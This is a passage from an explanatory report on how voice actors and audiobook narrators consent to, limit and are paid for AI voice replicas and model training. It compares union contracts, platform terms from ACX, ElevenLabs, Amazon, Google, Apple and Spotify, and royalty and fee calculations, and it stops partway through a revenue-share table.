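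The company has to take "commercially reasonable steps" to keep the model and related materials secure and prevent unauthorized use. This means it must make a sensible effort, but it doesn't have to guarantee that nobody will copy the model. If the company discovers a breach, it must try to stop the breach and promptly tell the union and the affected performers.

The indemnity clause requires Ethovox to protect performers from liability that arises when the company or its licensees use their recordings in the model. If a fraud victim sued everyone who had contributed to the model, for example, Ethovox would have to pay for the performers' defence. The clause would not compensate a narrator who lost bookings to synthetic voices, and it would be worth little if Ethovox went bankrupt, as Lovo did. The agreement leaves performers' other legal rights intact, including any right to sue over a recognizable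 copy.

The Ethovox agreement was due to expire on 31 October 2025 unless both sides extended it. The contributors' consent lasts as long as Ethovox uses the model, so expiry alone would not end it. But paying a session fee entitles Ethovox to create a model from the recordings only during the agreement's term, so the company would apparently need a new agreement to build another model after expiry.

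In his interview with Butera, NAVA's Tim Friedlander recommended Ethovox as the only ethical voice company he could name, although it had not yet launched. His recommendation deserves some caution, because NAVA lists Jones as a member of its own AI team. But he gave a good reason for it, saying that many competitors built on base models trained on scraped recordings or on material they considered free to use. Gilfry added that she did not know how Replica Studios and Narrativ had obtained their base models, even though both had union agreements. An actor could therefore approve every use of her replica and still have it run on a base model trained on the voices of people who had not consented.

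### Replicas for games and advertisements

The Replica Studios agreement of January 2024 let game developers license copies of actors' voices. Actors had the right to know which game would use their voice before they approved it, and they could rule out material such as sexual, religious or political content. The agreement covered only scripted dialogue in video games, and the company would have to negotiate separately with the union for games that generate dialogue during play. These terms come from GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members* (2024).

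Replica could also use the recordings for training and foundational models for up to three years if it paid the performers, according to Game Developer. An actor's approval of each game covered the use of her replica, but not what a base model had learned from her.

Narrativ, which signed with SAG-AFTRA in August 2024, runs an online marketplace where advertisers license voice replicas for audio commercials. SAG-AFTRA's *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract* requires the performer's informed consent for each brand. According to SAG-AFTRA, she sees the product and a draft of the advertisement and can always decline. Narrativ may not use her recordings or replica to train a base model. A similar arrangement for audiobooks would let a narrator read the manuscript before deciding whether her replica may narrate it.

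The 2025 Audio Commercials Contract, which SAG-AFTRA (2025) negotiated with the Joint Policy Committee, the body representing major advertisers and their agencies, covers much of the industry. A producer needs the performer's consent to make a replica, given in a signed rider or another signed document, and must provide a "reasonably specific description" of how it will use the replica. For any use beyond that description, the producer must write a new one and get consent again.

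Producers can ask for consent to commercials they haven't yet planned in detail, but only for the same advertiser and product line, and only within a limited period. They also need specific consent for anything a reasonable person might find offensive. A strike over the contract suspends all consent to new replica performances, so advertisers can't replace striking actors with their replicas.

The contract protects an actor less if she wants the job but not the replica. Producers should make reasonable efforts to ask about the replica at least 48 hours before the recording. If a producer first asks on the day and the actor refuses in good faith, the producer can dismiss her but must pay her for that day. She may lose any work that would have followed.

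A side agreement covers "dynamic" audio advertisements, whose wording changes to suit different audiences. Performers can opt out of any individual advertisement, according to SAG-AFTRA. The Joint Policy Committee's *2025 2028 AI Dynamic Audio Waiver Year Two* (2026) requires advertisers to pay a replica fee even if the replica is based on recordings from non-union work. Otherwise, an advertiser could avoid the fee by making the replica from old recordings that no union contract covered.

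### Who can agree to training

Unions have found it harder to restrict training than replicas. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television contract gave actors no express right to refuse training. In its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, the union said that it could not get an outright ban and that none of the Hollywood guilds had won a right of consent. The directors' agreement did not mention training. The writers had reserved the right to argue that their contract or some other law already prohibited training, and SAG-AFTRA said it had kept the same right without writing it into its contract.

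In 2025 the audio commercials contract went further, barring producers from using performances recorded under it to train generative AI, or letting anyone else do so, "without consent of the Union". The rule applies to old recordings as well as new ones. The union decides whether to consent, and the contract doesn't separately require it to ask the performer. But in its announcement of the deal, SAG-AFTRA wrote that companies could not train on performers' data "without consent", which a performer could easily take to mean her own.

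There is a case for leaving the decision to the union, because it can negotiate for thousands of performers at once. One performer's recordings add so little to a large training set that she has almost no bargaining power, and a developer could collect agreements from whoever most needed work. But the union could also agree to something that many performers dislike, and the contract gives them no individual opt-out. Ethovox's agreement is better on this point for existing recordings, because it involves the union but also requires the performer's own consent.

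The commercials contract also applies to a use that publicity law probably does not cover. If a producer prompts an AI system with an actor's recording and gets a new voice that nobody would recognize as hers, the producer still needs her consent and must negotiate payment with her.

Another rule forbids producers to use wholly synthetic performers mainly to save money. Publishers choose synthetic narration mainly for its low cost, so the same rule in audiobook contracts would prevent nearly all use of it. Publishers would probably resist such a rule much harder than advertisers did. They would more easily accept a rule limited to new books that would otherwise have had a human narrator.

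### Singers, animation and games

The Sound Recordings Code, the union's contract with record companies, has a separate agreement on AI. It requires a record company to get an artist's consent before releasing a recording that features a replica of her voice. The company must ask in a separate document with a reasonably specific description, and must ask again for each project, though an album counts as one project. The natural equivalent for audiobooks would be consent for each title.

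The code has several gaps that narrators would not want in their own agreements. It requires consent for the release but not for making the replica. A new voice blended from several singers does not count as a replica, so the consent rule does not apply to it. SAG-AFTRA's terms include no clause on training. If an artist disputes whether she consented and the company promptly tries to stop distributing the track, neither she nor the union can take the matter further. Artists who have earned at least $7 million in royalties can also give blanket consent when they sell their professional assets at market value.

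The code expires on 31 December 2026, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract with Groundbreaking A.I. Protections and 26.3% Compounded Wage Increase Approved*, so it was still in force at the start of that month but close to renegotiation.

| Agreement | What needs consent | How specific the request must be | Base-model training | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethovox, 2024 | Use of existing recordings in the model; for new recordings, consent is part of the engagement | One purpose, the foundational voice model | Allowed, as the purpose of the agreement | Only if extended beyond 31 October 2025 |
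| Replica Studios, 2024 | Making a replica and using it in a game | Names the game; actors can exclude types of content | Allowed for up to three years, with payment | Only if extended beyond its one-year term |
| Narrativ, 2024 | Making a replica and each use for a brand | Names the product and includes a draft advertisement | Forbidden | Only if renewed after 31 March 2025 |
| Audio Commercials Contract, 2025 | Making and using a replica | A reasonably specific description; advance consent limited to one product line | Only with the union's consent | Yes, until at least 31 March 2028 |
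| Sound Recordings Code, 2024 | Releasing a recording that features a replica | A reasonably specific description for each project | Not mentioned | Yes, until 31 December 2026 |

Television animation contracts that ran until 30 June 2026 defined "voice actor" as only a human and required producers to notify and negotiate with the union whenever they used an AI-generated voice instead, according to Engadget's *SAG-AFTRA ratifies TV animation contracts that establish AI protections for voice actors*. Video game performers won contract terms on AI after nearly a year on strike, according to Quartz's *Video game industry AI restrictions*.

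### Members' objections

Many voice actors first heard of the Replica Studios deal when the union SAG-AFTRA announced it. The union said that "affected members of the union's voiceover performer community" had approved it. Well-known game actors, including Shelby Young, Chris Hackney and Elias Toufexis, publicly disagreed, according to PC Gamer's *Actors union SAG-AFTRA announces ethical AI agreement with Replica*. One complaint was that "nobody in our community approved this".

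The union then explained that its Interactive Media Negotiating Committee had negotiated the deal. GameSpot reported that the union's constitution let the executive committee approve terms for a single company without a membership vote. The union therefore had the power to sign, but its original wording had suggested much wider approval than a committee's. When it announced the Narrativ and Ethovox deals later that year, the union named the committees that had approved them.

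Larger contracts do go to a member vote. According to SAG-AFTRA, 96.90% of votes were in favor of the 2025 commercials contracts and 97.69% were in favor of the Sound Recordings Code. These results are poor evidence of what members think about AI, because members could not reject the replica terms without also rejecting higher wages.

Some SAG-AFTRA members object to any use of AI because they see it as a threat to their livelihoods. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, replied that "more contractual protection, not less" would protect voice actors. He accepted that some would not want to work with AI companies, but thought those who did should have informed consent and fair pay. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Deal on AI Protections With Digital Replica Company Ethovox* reported both positions.

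Crabtree-Ireland is right that refusing every deal would not have stopped synthetic voices. Developers could already train on recordings they had found online, and a boycott of Ethovox would mainly have hurt the one company that had promised to ask for consent. But one narrator's consent does not protect other narrators. If a hundred narrators agree to train a good base model, it may take work from a thousand others who refused or were never asked. The Ethovox agreement shares revenue with contributors but offers nothing to the other narrators.

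The union also hoped that early deals would set standards for the rest of the industry. According to Game Developer, it acknowledged that the Replica terms would inform its negotiations with game companies. The Ethovox agreement is less useful here because it is expressly "non-precedential" and neither side may cite it elsewhere, though an audiobook producer could still copy its terms voluntarily.

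### Equity and the German dubbing boycott

Equity, the British performers' union, has made more use of data protection law. In 2025 it said it would help members send large numbers of subject access requests to technology and production companies. A company that receives one must normally tell the person what personal data it holds about them. This applies even if the company has never signed a union agreement, so performers can use the requests with developers that SAG-AFTRA's contracts don't cover. However, a performer would need a separate legal argument to make a company stop using her data.

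Equity also supported Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice actor who discovered that the train operator ScotRail was using a synthetic voice based on hers. The speech company ReadSpeaker had made the voice, called Iona, from recordings that Potter said she had understood to be for accessibility and e-learning. Her complaint was about the scope of her permission, which a reasonably specific description of the intended use is meant to settle before recording.

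In December 2025, Equity asked its film and television performers whether they would refuse digital scanning on set in order to win better AI terms. More than 99% of those who voted said yes. The ballot was indicative, so it did not authorize industrial action, but it showed producers how many actors might refuse.

German dubbing performers began turning down work for Netflix at the start of 2026 because they objected to a contract clause that would let the company use their recordings to train AI. Their association, the Verband Deutscher Sprecher:innen, complained that the clause did not make clear whether they would be paid for this use. Netflix warned that it might release programmes with German subtitles instead of dubbing.

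The boycott put pressure on Netflix because German viewers expect dubbing and often know the regular German voice of a foreign star. Netflix could not easily replace that voice halfway through a series. A publisher can usually give its next novel to a different narrator, so a boycott by audiobook narrators would need many more participants to have the same effect. Even a successful boycott would cover only future recordings, and the publisher would still have its old ones.

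## How narration platforms obtain and limit consent

Without published union terms for audiobooks, companies that offer AI narration largely decide for themselves how to ask narrators for consent. Some ask a narrator to approve each book, some let narrators rule out certain kinds of text, and others get a single permission that covers whatever their customers generate. In *fAIr Voices*, a pledge for companies that make synthetic voices, NAVA asks for "reasonable control over the types of work" a replica produces. The company and the actor should agree on that control in advance, and it can apply project by project.

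### Making a replica at ACX

Audible began testing voice replicas in September 2024, when it invited a small group of professional narrators to make them through ACX, Publishers Weekly reported. The programme is still a limited beta. ACX's *Voice Replica Beta Help for Producers* explains the steps to narrators, whom ACX calls producers.

Suppose Audible invites the narrator of *The Salt Road* to create a voice replica. She accepts through a link in an email, opens the replica option in her ACX profile and spends about a minute testing her recording equipment. She then downloads a set of scripts, spends about two and a half hours recording them in her own time, and uploads the files. She makes these recordings specifically for the replica, so she knows from the start how ACX will use them. When Lehrman and Sage recorded for Lovo, they did not know that their recordings would be used to build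 replicas.

ACX may take several weeks to make the voice replica, and then asks the narrator to review and approve it. ACX doesn't explain what happens to her recordings if she dislikes the result and drops out.

Once a narrator publishes her replica, she can search for books whose authors accept replicas. She chooses whether to audition for each book with the replica or a live reading. ACX generates a replica audition in up to 30 seconds and sends it to the author before she can edit it, so she could lose the job over a mispronounced character name. Since July 2025, authors have also been able to skip the audition and make her a direct offer, according to ACX's *Now in Beta* (2025). Production starts only if she accepts the offer.

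The narrator then edits the generated narration, correcting its pronunciation, pacing and pauses. The author reviews the finished chapters, according to ACX's *Voice Replica Production FAQ for rights holders*. The narrator credit on the book's store page gives her professional name followed by "voice replica", so listeners can see whose voice it is and that she didn't perform the book. The credit also ties her reputation to the result, which gives her a good reason to be choosy.

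ACX asks for consent title by title, and no other programme described here gives an ordinary narrator as much control over where her replica appears. However, ACX does not mention showing her the whole manuscript before she accepts an offer, so she might find a chapter she objects to only while editing it, after the short cancellation period has passed. Narrativ's actors, by contrast, see a draft advertisement before they decide. ACX also promotes replicas as a way to take on more projects at once, and a narrator with several books in production will probably read each one less carefully.

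### What ACX may do with the recordings

ACX promises that Audible will never use a replica "for commercial purposes" without the narrator's consent. ACX also states that recording data "may be referenced and used in continuing to develop the technology" for making high-quality replicas.

The two statements are compatible because one covers the replica and the other covers the recordings, but they involve different kinds of consent. The narrator agrees to the replica's use separately for each book, knowing the title and the author. By joining, she also gives a single consent for ACX to use her recordings in development, without knowing what it will develop. ACX mentions no way to refuse, no time limit and no separate payment for this use.

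"Develop" could mean that engineers listen to her scripts to find out why her replica mispronounces certain consonants, which she would presumably want. It could also mean adding her recordings to the training data of a base model that ACX uses to make replicas of other narrators. The wording allows both, and only the first is clearly in her interest.

Her recordings might even help train the stock voices that compete with her. ACX's promise does not rule this out, since a stock voice trained partly on her recordings would not be a replica of her. ACX narrators edit their replicas in a tool called Virtual Voice Studio, and authors use a tool of the same name to edit audiobooks made with Amazon's stock voices, but this is not evidence that the replicas and stock voices share a speech model.

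The words "for commercial purposes" leave a smaller gap, because an internal test or a research demonstration may not count as commercial. In its 2025 announcement, ACX promised more broadly that Audible would not separately use a replica "for any content" without approval, which should cover free audiobooks as well as paid ones.

ACX could fix most of this by treating work on the narrator's own replica as part of the service she signed up for and asking her separately about training models that will speak in other voices. NAVA's pledge would require the company to pay her for that training at an agreed rate. ACX also tells participants that the details of the beta are confidential under their account agreement. This is common in product tests, but it could make a narrator reluctant to show the terms to colleagues who might have noticed the sentence about recording data.

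### Stock voices at Amazon, Google and Apple

An author who doesn't want to deal with a narrator can choose a stock voice. According to Amazon's help pages, authors using Virtual Voice listen to samples and pick one voice for the whole book or a different one for each chapter.

In Amazon's *Terms and Conditions for the Beta Version of Audiobooks with Virtual Voice* (2026, updated 21 October), all the permissions come from the author. Amazon must have invited the book into the programme, and the author must hold the audio rights. She gives Amazon a licence to create the audiobook and offer it to customers, and Amazon owns the audio file. Amazon may also use the material she provides to improve its products. The terms do not disclose who recorded the voices, what those people agreed to or whether they can refuse a book. Amazon may have good contracts with them, but an author has no way to check.

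Amazon also reserves the right to add, remove or modify the voices "available for or applied to" these audiobooks. The words "applied to" seem to let it change the voice of an audiobook that is already on sale. An author who chose the voice carefully might resent that, but it could help the person whose voice was used. If she withdrew her permission, Amazon would be free to replace her voice in existing audiobooks.

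Google lets authors choose from "a wide variety of narrator voices". Google's *Auto-narrated audiobooks program policies* require authors to own the audiobook rights. Authors may download the finished files and sell them in other shops, provided the audiobook is also on Google Play at no higher price. An audiobook that uses a Google voice could therefore be sold in almost any audiobook shop. Google does not disclose who the people behind these voices are or what they agreed to.

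Google also accepts auto-narrated books with sexually suggestive content that has no artistic, educational or political purpose, where local law permits. The author must mark such a book as mature, switch off the preview and charge at least $1. Nothing in the policies indicates that the people behind the voices can opt out of these books. Actors could exclude sexual content under the Replica Studios agreement for video games, so some performers clearly want this choice. Google may have addressed this in private contracts.

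Apple gives the author less choice. She specifies a type of voice, and Apple selects one to suit the book. She can't change the voice after submitting her request. The book appears in the store as "Narrated by Apple Books", according to Apple's instructions to authors. Apple refuses erotica, which incidentally keeps its speakers' voices out of the genre, whether or not any of them asked for that.

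Apple discloses slightly more than the other two about how it made its voices. In *Every book deserves to be heard*, it credits linguists, quality control specialists and audio engineers, and says it adapted its speech technology for long books "working alongside publishers, authors, and narrators". It doesn't identify the narrators there, and they might have recorded the voices or only given advice about pacing. The phrase will sound odd to narrators who learned in 2023 that Apple had a licence to train on their Findaway audiobooks.

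Companies have decent reasons not to publish speakers' names. Some stock voices blend many speakers, so there is no single person to name. An actor who sold a voice for general use may also not want her name connected with 40,000 self-published books. But a company could describe the consent without naming anyone. It could say, for instance, that one actor recorded the voice specifically for audiobooks, agreed to all genres except erotica, and can end the arrangement. Authors have a practical interest in knowing this because Oetken thought a voice supplier's customers could face liability.

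### ElevenLabs' library of shared voices

ElevenLabs runs a library where people license replicas of their own voices to its customers. They start the process themselves, so in that sense their consent is clearer than with any stock voice. Once they share a replica, though, they have much less control than they would at ACX.

ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026), last revised on 6 March, requires contributors to make replicas from their own unaltered voices and to consent to the processing of their voice data. Contributors may not live in Illinois, and anyone who moves there must tell the company and remove their voice. ElevenLabs gives no reason for this rule, but the state's biometric privacy law is the obvious explanation.

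When she shares the replica, she authorizes ElevenLabs to let its other customers generate speech with it. Nobody has to show her a title or a text. If the novelist who wrote *The Salt Road* found her voice in the library, he could have it read the sequel, and she might learn about it only from a listener. Publishers Weekly describes ElevenLabs tools that let a customer select a narrator, add music, and then export the audiobook or publish it directly through services including Spotify.

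A narrator's main control over what her ElevenLabs replica reads is a setting called Live Moderation. If she switches it on, the company checks customers' text against a list of prohibited categories before the replica reads it. ElevenLabs does not guarantee that the check will stop every forbidden text, and warns that it may slow the replica down, which could put some customers off.

If she switches the setting on after sharing the voice, it applies only to customers who add her voice from then on, and existing customers carry on without the check. ElevenLabs doesn't mention any way for her to write her own categories. A general filter might block a violent scene in a good crime novel but allow a political pamphlet that she would never have agreed to read.

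She may also have little say over the kind of product that uses her voice. ElevenLabs writes that it "may allow you to make" the replica available in its Reader app, which reads texts aloud to individual users. For ElevenAgents, its product for spoken conversations with AI agents, it says "we may make" the replica available. The wording suggests that she decides whether her voice appears in the Reader app, while the company decides for ElevenAgents. A narrator who joined to read novels could become the voice of a shop's customer service agent, speaking sentences that nobody wrote or checked beforehand.

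ElevenLabs can rename a narrator's voice or rewrite its description without telling her, so she can't count on the kind of credit ACX gives. She can remove the voice after a notice period, but audio that customers have already made remains in use.

ElevenLabs obtains broader consent still for training. According to Terms.Law's *What ElevenLabs's Terms Actually Say*, the company takes a perpetual and irrevocable licence to train its models on users' voices and content, but promises not to sell anyone's voice as a standalone product without permission. As at ACX, the promise covers the recognizable voice, and a single permission given at the start covers everything a model might learn from the recordings.

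This arrangement could suit someone who wants occasional income from a pleasant voice and doesn't want to read manuscripts. It is a poor fit for a professional narrator whose listeners follow her from book to book, because she can't stop her replica from being used for books she would have turned down.

### Famous voices

Michael Caine licensed his voice to ElevenLabs in late 2025, and the company released its audiobook of the *Odyssey*, which uses a replica of his voice, in June 2026. TheWrap reports that four producers made the 13-hour audiobook in six weeks, using 20 other AI voices and AI-generated music and sound effects.

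Caine evidently knew about this particular book. In ElevenLabs' announcement, which calls the replica his official AI voice, he said it was "a pleasure to be a part of this retelling". Few people behind a synthetic narrator have endorsed a title so publicly. His statement doesn't show that his licence lets him veto individual books, since he might only have agreed to help promote this one. The announcement doesn't identify anyone behind the other 20 voices, so listeners can't tell from it who, if anyone, consented to the use of their voices for the characters.

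Michael Caine's voice replica already has a use beyond audiobooks. The University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) announces a study in which listeners will compare the replica with genuine recordings of him. The university presents this as Caine's choice, which would fit a licence that requires his approval for each project, but would also fit a broad licence with a cooperative licensor.

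Michael Caine's voice is in ElevenLabs' Iconic Voice Marketplace, a separate catalogue of famous voices. Liza Minnelli also agreed to join, and the catalogue includes replicas of dead people's voices, such as those of Maya Angelou and Babe Ruth, according to The A.V. Club's *Odysseus to face AI-generated Michael Caine in new The Odyssey audiobook*.

### Consent for the dead

When a speaker is dead, the estate usually gives consent. In 2024 ElevenLabs made deals with the estates of Judy Garland and Laurence Olivier for its Reader app, which lets users choose a famous voice to read them a novel. Liza Minnelli, Garland's daughter, spoke for the Garland estate, according to AOL's *Laurence Olivier, Judy Garland and James Dean to narrate audiobooks*.

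Users pick the texts themselves, so the estates could hardly approve each title and set a limit by category instead. Playbill's *Your Next Audio Book Might Be Read by Judy Garland* reports that the estates made sure the app would not let the voices read inappropriate text. That is probably adequate for private listening, because a dull thriller read in Garland's voice to one user at home does her reputation far less harm than the same recording would if it were sold in a shop.

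Commercial audiobooks call for more care, and the number of titles using one voice can grow quickly. *AI Lets Dead Actors Narrate Audiobooks* (Hwang, 2023) reports that the speech company DeepZen used the voice of Edward Herrmann, an actor and prolific audiobook narrator who died in 2014, on nearly a hundred recent titles. A family that insisted on reading every manuscript first would have had to read nearly a hundred books.

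The Australian audiobook company Bolinda uses a dead author's voice more narrowly. In 2026 it announced an exclusive agreement with the estate of the romantic novelist Barbara Cartland to develop audiobooks from her catalogue of more than 700 titles. Cartland died in 2000 and could not be asked for her consent, but her granddaughter Tara Parker, who manages the estate, welcomed the partnership. Each audiobook opens with a greeting and closes with a goodbye in a clone of Cartland's voice, and professional actors read the novel.

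Bolinda's agreement covers a whole catalogue, but it restricts how the cloned voice can be used in each book. For a dead speaker, this may be a better safeguard than a list of forbidden subjects. Someone can check a short welcome message in a minute, and the books are Cartland's own, so the clone doesn't associate her with someone else's story.

The source of the recordings is less clear. Bolinda gave no further details when The Bookseller asked how it had developed the voice. If the company used old interviews, a broadcaster might own the copyright, which the estate's permission would not cover.

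It is reasonable to let a dead speaker's estate decide how her voice may be used, because estates often include people who knew the speaker and they already manage her work. They also earn money when they consent. A living speaker could prevent some of the guesswork by leaving written instructions about which uses, if any, her heirs may allow.

### Spotify's rules

Spotify makes audiobooks with its own AI narration tool and also accepts AI-narrated audiobooks from providers "like Google Play Books, ElevenLabs, and more", according to its current rules, *Digital voice narration*. The person uploading the book ticks a box to declare that the narration is synthetic, and Spotify adds a sentence saying so to the book's description. An earlier Spotify announcement gave the wording as "This audiobook is narrated by a digital voice." If an author later replaces the synthetic narration with a human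 reading, she unticks the box and Spotify removes the sentence. Spotify does not currently pass audiobooks with synthetic narration on to its referral partners.

Spotify originally had authors submit unmodified files from Google Play Books and set the narrator credit automatically from those files, according to Spotify's *Digital Voice Narration (AI Narration) FAQs*. Someone who used Google's tool therefore couldn't easily pass off its voice as human. Spotify now accepts files from many providers and relies on the uploader to tick the box that adds the label.

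Spotify doesn't ask for any information about the speaker's consent in these rules. The added sentence also doesn't distinguish a stock voice from a replica of a living narrator, although the book trade's metadata standard has separate codes for the two. A listener who recognizes a narrator's voice in one of these books can't tell from the label whether the narrator agreed to its use.

Audiobooks made with Spotify's own tool carry a "Digital Voice" label. The author chooses from what Spotify calls "premium voice models" supplied by ElevenLabs, and must approve the audiobook before it goes on sale. Spotify doesn't disclose whose voices these are or how often ElevenLabs asks the speakers for permission.

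Spotify says it doesn't use submitted manuscripts or audiobooks to train generative AI models, Albanese reports. Authors can upload human narration through the same service, so if the promise covers those files too, it protects narrators who never dealt with Spotify. That protection would matter after the dispute over Findaway, which Spotify owns. The promise doesn't protect the people whose recordings ElevenLabs had already used to build the voices.

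### How often each programme asks

| Programme | Who consents to the use of the voice | How often | Consent to training on the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACX voice replicas | The narrator | For each title | Once, on joining, for developing the technology |
| Amazon Virtual Voice | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google auto-narration | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
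| Apple digital narration | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Spotify's creation tool | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for the voices; Spotify says it does not train on authors' submissions |
| ElevenLabs' Voice Library | The person who shares her voice | Once, with an optional filter by category | Once, according to Terms.Law |
| Caine's *Odyssey* | Caine | He endorsed this title; the terms of his licence are not public | Not disclosed |
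| Garland and Olivier in the Reader app | Their estates | Once, with limits by category | Not disclosed |
| Cartland's audiobooks | Her estate | Once for the catalogue, for openings and closings only | Not disclosed |

ACX can ask its narrators about every title because they edit each book anyway, so the question adds little work. ElevenLabs' customers may want only a paragraph, and they want it immediately. If each of them had to wait for a narrator to approve the text, most would pick another voice. That is a fair argument against title-by-title consent for short clips, but a weak one for audiobooks, because an author who has spent a year writing a novel can wait a few days for an answer.

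A library could also let a narrator approve her replica for particular authors or series. She might read the first *Salt Road* novel, approve the author, and let him use her replica for the sequels unless she objected within a week of receiving each manuscript. She would have less to read than at ACX, and the uses of her replica would surprise her less often than in ElevenLabs' library.

None of these arrangements is easy to apply to training. A voice replica reads one book at a time, so its owner can approve or refuse each one. Her meaningful choice about a base model comes before training starts, and ACX currently makes that choice part of the decision to join.

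## How payment is calculated

A narrator can charge for her time, the length of the finished audio, each copy sold, each use of her voice, or a share of what a model earns. Fees for time or length give her a known sum soon after she finishes. Royalties, usage fees and revenue shares could bring her much more or almost nothing, depending on later sales and use.

### Fees for time and length

A session fee pays for time in the studio:

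session fee = first-hour rate + (half-hour rate × further half hours)

SAG-AFTRA's agreement with Ethovox sets the rates at $563 for the first hour and $148 for each additional half hour. A five-hour studio session therefore pays $563 + (8 × $148) = $1,747. Ethovox must also contribute 18.75% of that amount to the union's health and retirement plans. The rates follow the union's contract for corporate and educational work. That contract's rates rose to $614 and $161 on 1 November 2025 (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). If Ethovox and the union extended their agreement, the same session would now pay $1,902, and the contribution would be 20.25%.

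Most audiobook work pays by length instead:

fee = rate per finished hour × finished hours

The narrator of the ten-hour novel *The Salt Road* would earn $4,000 at $400 per finished hour, a rate that includes editing. Most producers work five to seven hours for each finished hour, according to ACX's *How royalties work*, so she would earn about $57 to $80 per hour of work.

Rates vary widely. Good e-Reader's *How to Make Money on Audible with AI* lists rates on ACX of $10 to $100 per finished hour for beginners and $100 to $500 for experienced narrators. At $10 per finished hour, a ten-hour novel pays $100 for more than a week's work. Union rates start higher. SAG-AFTRA (2013) announced $150 to $240 per finished hour for narrators at BeeAudio, and Narration Box, which sells AI narration, gives the union minimum as $250.

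### Royalties for a live reading and for a replica

Under a royalty share, the narrator's pay depends on sales:

royalty = narrator's percentage × the audiobook's revenue

Audible now pays out 50% of revenue for titles that an author sells only through Audible and its partners. A live narrator and the author get 25% each. If the narrator uses a voice replica, she gets 12.5% and the author gets 37.5%. For older titles, Audible still pays them 20% each for a live reading, or 10% to the narrator and 30% to the author for a replica, but those rates expire at the end of 2026. The narrator's royalties run for seven years in either case.

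Suppose *The Salt Road* sells 1,000 copies and brings in $10 per copy after deductions, for a total of $10,000. The hybrid deal in the table, which ACX calls Royalty Share Plus, combines the usual royalty with a reduced fee, assumed here to be $100 per finished hour.

| Arrangement | Narrator gets | Author keeps | Narrator's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, $400 per finished hour | $4,000 | $1,000 | 50–70 |
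| Live, royalty share | $2,500 | $2,500 | 50–70 |
| Live, hybrid | $3,500 | $1,500 | 50–70 |
| Replica, royalty share | $1,250 | $3,750 | 2.5 once, plus editing each book |

Whether the replica pays better per hour depends on how long the editing takes. A live narrator who spends 60 hours on the royalty-share edition earns about $42 an hour. She would earn the same rate with the replica if she spent 30 hours, including the two and a half she needs to record the scripts before her first book. If she spent ten hours listening to a ten-hour audiobook and another ten on corrections, she would earn about $60 an hour, but a book full of invented place names could easily need enough extra correction to remove the advantage.

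The comparison also assumes that the two editions sell equally well. A human reading might well sell better, but the author would still earn more from the replica unless the human reading brought in at least 50% more. For example, a live edition that earned $14,000 would pay the author and the narrator $3,500 each, while a replica edition that earned $10,000 would pay the author $3,750 and the narrator $1,250. The split therefore gives authors a reason to prefer replicas even when human narration attracts more listeners.

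A royalty share carries less risk with a replica, because the narrator mostly risks her own time. Self-Publishing Advice reports that live narrators who hire help pay about $75 per finished hour for editing and $25 for proof-listening. That comes to $1,000 for the ten finished hours of *The Salt Road*. The same article gives a typical narrator's share as about $2 per sale, so a live narrator would need 500 sales to recover the money. Since July 2025, according to ACX, its replica narrators have also been able to ask for a per-finished-hour fee or a hybrid deal, at a rate they negotiate with the author. A narrator who expected to spend 20 hours editing the same book and wanted $42 an hour would need to ask for $84 per finished hour.

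Subscriptions complicate royalties because most members don't buy each book separately. According to ACX's *Audible's New Royalty Model*, Audible takes what a member paid that month, less discounts, taxes and fees, and divides it among the titles the member listened to or chose, in proportion to their ordinary prices. If $15 remains and the member listens to two $20 books and one $10 book, each $20 book is credited with $6, which pays a live narrator $1.50 or a replica narrator 75 cents. If the member had listened to only one book, it would have been credited with the full $15, which would have paid a live narrator $3.75 or a replica narrator about $1.88.

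Authors must move their older titles to this system by the end of the year to keep selling them through Audible. A narrator on a royalty share can't move a title herself, and ACX suggests that she contact the author if she is worried.

### Fees for each use

Advertisers pay for making a commercial and again for running it:

payment = creation fee + customization fee + use fee

The Joint Policy Committee's *AI and Dynamic Audio Commercial Waiver* sets the union rates from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027 for voice replicas in audio advertisements that adapt to the listener. A commercial made with a replica costs $600.60, and adapting it, for example to the local weather, costs another $300.30. Unlimited digital use costs $521.92 for four weeks, $835.08 for 13 weeks or $1,670.15 for a year. One customized commercial running for 13 weeks therefore pays the performer $1,735.98. The advertiser also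 owes health and retirement contributions. XR's *2025 SAG-AFTRA Audio Commercials Contract* gives the standard rate as 23.5%, which is about $408 here.

So one short commercial pays more than the narrator of *The Salt Road* would earn from 1,000 sales of its replica edition. Performers on Narrativ, the marketplace for advertising replicas, can set their own minimum rates, but union members can't set them below the contract minimums, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Narrativ FAQs*.

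ElevenLabs pays people who share their voices according to how much text its customers generate:

payment = (characters generated by paying customers ÷ 1,000) × rate

ElevenLabs sets the rate using factors such as the customer's subscription and the notice period the voice owner chooses. A longer notice period may raise the rate. Voice owners earn nothing when customers on free plans use their voices. In conversations with AI agents, the rate can't exceed one cent a minute. The company usually pays weekly once a voice owner has earned $10, according to ElevenLabs' *Payouts*.

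In a 2025 guide, ElevenLabs gave a default rate of about $0.03 per 1,000 characters and said that owners of exceptional voices could ask for up to $0.20. It equated a ten-minute script with 9,000 characters. On that basis, *The Salt Road* has about 540,000 characters, and the voice owner would earn $16.20 at the default rate or $108 at the highest. The payment would not grow if the novel became a bestseller. On ACX, the replica royalty would exceed $16.20 with the thirteenth sale at $10.

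The voice owner does no editing and hardly any other work after the initial recording, but she can't predict her income well. Robo Rhythms' *ElevenLabs voice cloning rewards are shrinking* reports that earnings per 1,000 characters fell from 2.1–2.6 cents to as little as 0.9 cents in December 2025, even though usage was at its highest. On one day, more than 600,000 characters earned $1.75, whereas similar use had previously earned around $8. This is one blog's experience, but it is consistent with a rate that depends on who the customers are.

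### A share of a base model's revenue

Because nobody can trace a base model's sales to one contributor, Ethovox's agreement divides a fixed percentage of the model's revenue by hours of audio:

revenue share = 3.6% × model's gross revenue × (performer's hours ÷ all performers' hours)

If the model brings in $2 million in a year, the performers' pool is $72,000. A performer who supplied five of the 1,000 training hours gets 0.5% of the pool, or $360, in addition to her $1,747 in session fees. The table shows her annual revenue share for models of other sizes.

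| Annual revenue | 1,000 training hours | 10,000 training hours | 100,000 training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
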